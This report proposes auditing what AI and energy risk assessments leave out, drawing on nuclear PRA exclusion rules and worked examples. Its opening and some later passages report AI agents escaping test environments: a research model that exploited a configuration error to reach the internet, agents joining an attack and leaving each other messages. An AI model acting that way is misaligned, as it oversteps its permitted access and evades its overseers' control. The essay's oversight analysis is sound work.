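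A second breach has already tested part of this. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the model's work went on for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September the delay came before the order, so the automatic pause is probably the more useful change.

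OpenAI's new rules cover more stages but leave its list of risks largely unchanged. Better containment in the laboratory does not address the risk of persuasion, for example. OpenAI can also change the rules, since they are its own. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the internal group that reviews safety decisions, and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. California sued OpenAI in November over what it says were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments, and is asking a judge to order safeguards.

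## How to audit the scope of an assessment

Nuclear engineers have some of the most developed rules for deciding what a risk assessment may leave out. An American nuclear plant owner who wants to change, say, how often staff test a pump can support the request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment lists the events that could start an accident and works out which safety systems would then have to fail to cause core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. It then adds up the frequencies of these combinations of events and failures.

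*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Parameter uncertainty concerns values, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a seal behaves when it loses cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from risks that the analysis leaves out. In the terms used for solar forecasts, it is the possibility of an omission error before anyone knows the outcome.

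### Known and unknown exclusions

Completeness uncertainty can be known or unknown. An analyst may know about a risk and leave it out because nobody has a method for calculating it, the plant has no earthquake analysis yet, or the risk looks too small to justify the work. Other risks are missing because nobody has recognised them. Ageing equipment and the way a company is organised fall in between, since engineers know they matter but don't agree on how to include them.

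A calculation can account only for known exclusions. If a known risk is missing from the model, the plant owner can add it, or narrow the request so that the risk no longer affects it, for example by not changing any equipment that would help in a fire. The owner can also show that the risk is too small to affect the decision, which engineers call screening it out. For unknown risks, the NRC relies on safety margins and on monitoring the plant after the change.

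The owner of a plant can sometimes screen out a risk with an argument in words, for example that an avalanche can't hit a plant in a desert. Otherwise the owner has to calculate how much the risk contributes. Under one of the limits that Drouin and colleagues give, an analyst can drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its type of hazard, provided that all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. Without the combined limit, an analyst could split a risk that makes up a quarter of the total into fifty pieces of 0.5% each and drop them all. The closer the plant's calculated risk is to the NRC's limit, the stronger the case for an exclusion has to be.

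Several of these rules match complaints about the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of the accident risk of commercial reactors. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that no such study can be complete. They asked for reasonable assurance that the omitted accidents add only a little to the risk, and were not convinced of this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people. The study's team had said that the many improbable sequences it dropped added little risk in total. The reviewers saw no reason to doubt this but had not checked it. Under the NRC's combined limit, the analyst must now add up the risk from everything left out.

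The reviewers disagreed about how much risk came from accidents nobody had thought of. In the three years since the study, no newly found accident sequence had doubled or tripled the estimated risk, so some of them concluded that unidentified accidents would multiply it by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that a reactor was far safer than was already known from its operating record.

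A well-chosen list of risks doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. The NRC partly rejected the Reactor Safety Study in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, but the study had correctly identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that March. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules gave too little attention to small leaks and human errors, which the study had ranked as important.

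### Eight steps

The proposed steps below adapt the nuclear rules to forecasts and AI assessments, and add steps suggested by the energy and telecommunications cases. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. State the decision and the quantity it depends on.
2. Work backwards from the outcome to every channel that could produce it, with people who did not write the assessment.
3. Record each exclusion and the reason for it.
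4. Bound the direction and size of each exclusion's effect.
5. Check whether the excluded items change the included ones.
6. Add an explicit catch-all category.
7. Name the observation that would bring each excluded item back in.
8. Score the omissions afterwards.

An audit starts with the decision the assessment informs, because that determines which omissions matter. For example, a plant owner who wants to change a rule that applies only while the reactor is running does not need an analysis of accidents during shutdown. The quantity being estimated needs a unit and a period, such as "chance of a severe incident in the first year", because otherwise nobody can tell whether an omission is large.

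Working backwards means starting from the outcome and asking how it could come about, whereas authors usually start from what their model contains. Asking "how could people here get electricity from the sun?" brings up rooftop panels, which someone asking "how many solar power stations will companies build?" would miss. The outsiders should make their lists before seeing the assessment's list, because people who have seen a short list tend to treat it as nearly complete (the pruning bias found in the experiments with fault trees). They should also know different things from the authors, so an installer, a customs officer or an insurer may be more useful than another modeller.

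Assessors leave things out for different reasons, and each reason needs its own check.

| Reason for the exclusion | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| It does not bear on the decision | Whether the decision could change it |
| It is too small | The bound, and the total of everything dropped as too small |
| There are no data or methods | The bound, because a lack of data is no sign that a risk is small |
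| Another body covers it | Whether that body has published an assessment |
| A rule requires it, such as assuming current law | What the result would be without the rule |

A bound is a figure that the true effect is very unlikely to exceed. For a risk, it has to cover both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. Drouin and colleagues warn that a milder version of a hazard can matter more than the extreme one. For example, a flood that comes once a century may add more risk than the worst flood possible. They also do not let an owner screen out a hazard by pointing out that the plant meets its design rules. By the same logic, an AI company should not exclude a risk merely because its usage policy forbids the behaviour. For forecasts, the auditor also needs to know whether an omission raises or lowers the estimate.

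Checking interactions matters because failures that look independent often are not. Three operator errors that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance would have a 1 in a billion chance of all happening if they were independent. But one confusing alarm could cause several errors in a row, so the NRC's guidance suggests assuming a combined chance of at least 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher, unless a detailed analysis justifies less. Copies of one AI model are probably even less independent than human operators, since hundreds of agents joined the same attack in the July 2026 breach.

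The catch-all category needs a number, even a rough one. Past assessments can provide it if somebody has counted how much of the later harm came from causes the assessments didn't list. A safe operating record also helps, because it covers every cause, including unknown ones. For example, if reactors had run for a hypothetical 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, the rate would very probably be below 1% per reactor-year. The record is a weaker guide for AI, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

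An exclusion that is right when the assessor makes it can be wrong a year later. Plant analysts may ignore tornado debris because a barrier stops it, but that assumption fails whenever workers have moved the barrier. Each exclusion therefore needs an observation that would reopen it, a threshold for that observation, and a person assigned to check it.

For scoring, people who have not seen the first list should make a second list of the things that turned out to matter. The scorers should also count the exclusions that did no harm. Otherwise the audit will select for failures, as collections of famous forecasting errors do.

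### A release assessment with two gaps

Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of a severe incident in its first year is below 4%. (The numbers here are invented.) Its assessment covers biological weapons at 0.4%, cyberattacks at 1.1% and loss of control at 0.5%. The total is 2.0%, so the company plans to release the model.

The auditors find two exclusions, theft of the model and customers who run thousands of copies of it together. They put the chance of a theft at no more than 5%, and the chance that a thief then causes a severe incident at no more than 10%, so the bound for theft is 0.5%. At most 30 customers are likely to run that many copies together, each with no more than a 0.1% chance of causing a severe incident, so the bound for these customers is 3%.

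Adding both bounds gives 5.5%, which is above the limit. The theft risk alone would not have mattered, since 2.5% is still well below 4%. The audit shows only that the company can no longer say the risk is below 4%, not that the risk is 5.5%. Adding the figures is safe even if the risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If the risks were independent, the exact figure would be 5.4%.

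The auditors raise the total by up to 0.5 points because copies working together might also make cyberattacks easier. To estimate the catch-all, they look at earlier models and find that the covered risks accounted for two-thirds of incidents, while the other third came from things that nobody had named, even as exclusions. The total is then 2.0 ÷ (2/3), or 3.0%, so the catch-all is 1.0%.

| | Original assessment | After the audit | With large groups of copies banned |
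|---|---|---|---|
| Three covered risks | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Theft of the model | – | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Many copies working together | – | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Effect of those copies on cyberattacks | – | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Catch-all | – | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 2.0% | 7.0% | 3.85% |

Like a plant owner, the company can either study the use of many copies properly, which may show that the real risk is far below the bound, or narrow the release. The last column shows the total if the company bans large groups of copies and a tenth of the customers who would have run them evade the ban. This total is below the limit again, but so close to it that a nuclear regulator would want much stronger evidence than for a total of 0.4%.

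### The International AI Safety Report under audit

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers only emerging risks from general-purpose AI. It is harder to audit because it informs many decisions and does not combine its risks into a total, so the auditor has to choose one decision to check its scope against. The table uses the example of a minister deciding which AI risks need new government staff.

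| Step | Applied to the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Decision and quantity | Where to put new staff; harm from AI to the country's residents over five years |
| Channels, listed backwards | A privacy regulator, a trade union and a discrimination lawyer would probably name privacy and bias, which the edition dropped, and systems built for one use, which it never covered |
| Exclusions and reasons | The evidence on emerging risks is the least certain, and other bodies can cover the rest |
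| Direction and size | Leaving out harms makes the total too low; complaints and court cases could give a first idea of the size |
| Interactions | Personal data can make manipulation more precise, so privacy bears on a risk that the edition does cover |
| Catch-all | A reserve of staff with no assigned risk |
| Observation that reopens the item | The new United Nations panel publishes its work without covering privacy or bias |
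| Scoring | In 2028, list the harms from AI that regulators recorded and count how many had a section in the 2026 edition |

The reason for the exclusions is the most useful entry for the minister, who can check it. The counts in the MIT database suggest that others are covering bias and privacy, but the minister still has to find out whether any organization has assessed them for this country. The scope of the 2026 edition seems reasonable for scientists reviewing uncertain evidence, but it leaves a gap for a minister allocating staff, who should not rely on the edition alone.

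### Testing the steps on old mistakes

Three of the misses in official forecasts give a rough test. It favours the audit, since anyone running it now knows what happened.

The audit would have found the EIA's assumption of current law immediately, because the agency publishes it. To bound its effect, an auditor could have rerun the model with the tax credits renewed. For American wind power, that run would have given about the right answer, as the EIA's April 2009 update did. The same method would have helped much less with the IEA's solar projections. The policy rule probably explains only a small part of the gap, so a bound calculated with the IEA's own model would have been too low. An auditor could have come much closer by extrapolating recent growth instead of using the model. But commercial forecasters were cautious too, and the IEA might well have dismissed such a bound as absurd.

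Rooftop solar is the clearest success. Anyone listing the ways people get solar power would have named rooftops, and an auditor could have found the missing capacity within days from the American solar industry's totals or the customs records of panels shipped to Pakistan. After correcting the base year, the forecaster would still have had to choose a growth rate for rooftops.

These checks would mostly have missed smartphones. A reviewer from another part of the ITU might have added the mobile internet to the 2005 list, since ITU staff had been writing about it since 2000, but that would not have shown how heavily people would use it. Actual traffic was more than five times some of the estimates, so a catch-all allowance would have had to be more than four times as large as everything on the list, and no forecaster would have published that. A rule to reopen the forecast after a specific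 observation would have been more useful. In one forecast, data traffic caught up with voice in 2015. A rule to reopen that forecast if this happened before 2012 would have taken effect in 2009, two years before the ITU's review.

The audit would not have prevented the ITU's overestimate in 2015, because most of that error came from a growth rate that was within the forecast's scope. A careless auditor could have made the overestimate worse by asking the ITU to include more drivers of growth.

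OpenAI's July breach falls in the middle. An auditor who asked how the company's models could damage someone else's computers would have to consider every place where a capable model has hacking tools, including the company's own tests. But the bound would have depended on what the model could do, which OpenAI underestimated. A rule to stop the tests if agents began leaving each other messages might have worked better, since one team saw agents doing this in late May.

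### Who can do the audit

Outsiders can take the first three steps using only a published document. Judging size usually requires inside knowledge, such as how many copies of a model run at once and which of them the company monitors. Outside assessors who have that knowledge mostly get it by agreement with the company.

Those agreements have limited what the assessors examine or publish. The evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account (METR, 2026). OpenAI calls its work with outside laboratories open-ended because the teams use their own methods, but each project concerns a particular capability. An assessor assigned one capability can find that OpenAI has misjudged it, but has no reason to ask which capabilities are missing from the list.

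Outside review can still expose weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure this, and METR found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the review. Auditing the scope would also have meant checking which risks had no section in the report.

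Assessors with an employee's access are much more likely to notice a test that nobody monitors than assessors who receive a model and a questionnaire. Two companies gave assessors more freedom in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

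METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of single models, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically rather than wait for releases. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An assessment with this scope would include a research model that a company never plans to sell, like the one that caused most of the damage in July. METR could still disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

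In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the White House published dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

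The companies will hire auditors a month before their standards are due, so an auditor could question what the standards cover while staff are still writing them. An auditor who only checks compliance afterwards will miss whatever the standards leave out.

### Objections

Anybody can imagine another risk, so the lists could grow without end. The nuclear rules limit the work by requiring only a line for any item that could not change the decision. They also limit the combined total, so that many small risks cannot add up to a large omission. If the company in the invented example applied the nuclear percentages to its 4% limit, it could drop any risk below 0.04%, as long as the dropped risks added up to less than 0.2%. It could therefore drop four risks of just under 0.04% without further work, but not twenty. Bounding minor risks still takes experts' time away from studying the major ones.

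Critics could also call the numbers falsely precise. Reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, yet they still disagreed about the Reactor Safety Study. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether its core-melt estimate was too high or too low. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study was probably too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was off by a factor of less than 4. AI assessors have much less data, and readers can mistake a bound of 3% for a measurement when they see it in a table.

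Lewis and colleagues recommended stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what nobody can quantify, except by setting bounds. An auditor can also ask how large an omitted risk would have to be to change the decision, which in the example is 2 percentage points. The company then only has to argue that the risk is smaller than that, which may be possible without an exact figure. If it can't, the assessment does not support the release. However, Drouin and colleagues warn that deliberately pessimistic figures can hide the risks that matter most, so an auditor should keep bounds separate from best estimates, as the rows of the example do.

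The hardest objection to answer is that the companies under assessment have a say in the scope of the audit. Nuclear plant owners also write their own assessments and decide what to screen out, but NRC staff check those decisions and can reject the application. The assessors in the AI agreements can't block a release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure, but companies provide the access and the computing credits. Most of the assessments the paper lists were partnerships with the developer. Those done without company involvement include three assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

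Assessors could reduce errors from scope exclusions by publishing the terms of their assessments along with their findings, including what they asked to examine and what the company refused. Readers of METR's investigation of the July breach can see that its terms did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and can look elsewhere for that. A company could also let the assessor choose one subject in each audit without its approval. A list of the risks that a company has not assessed should contain few trade secrets, so it would seldom have a good reason to redact the list.
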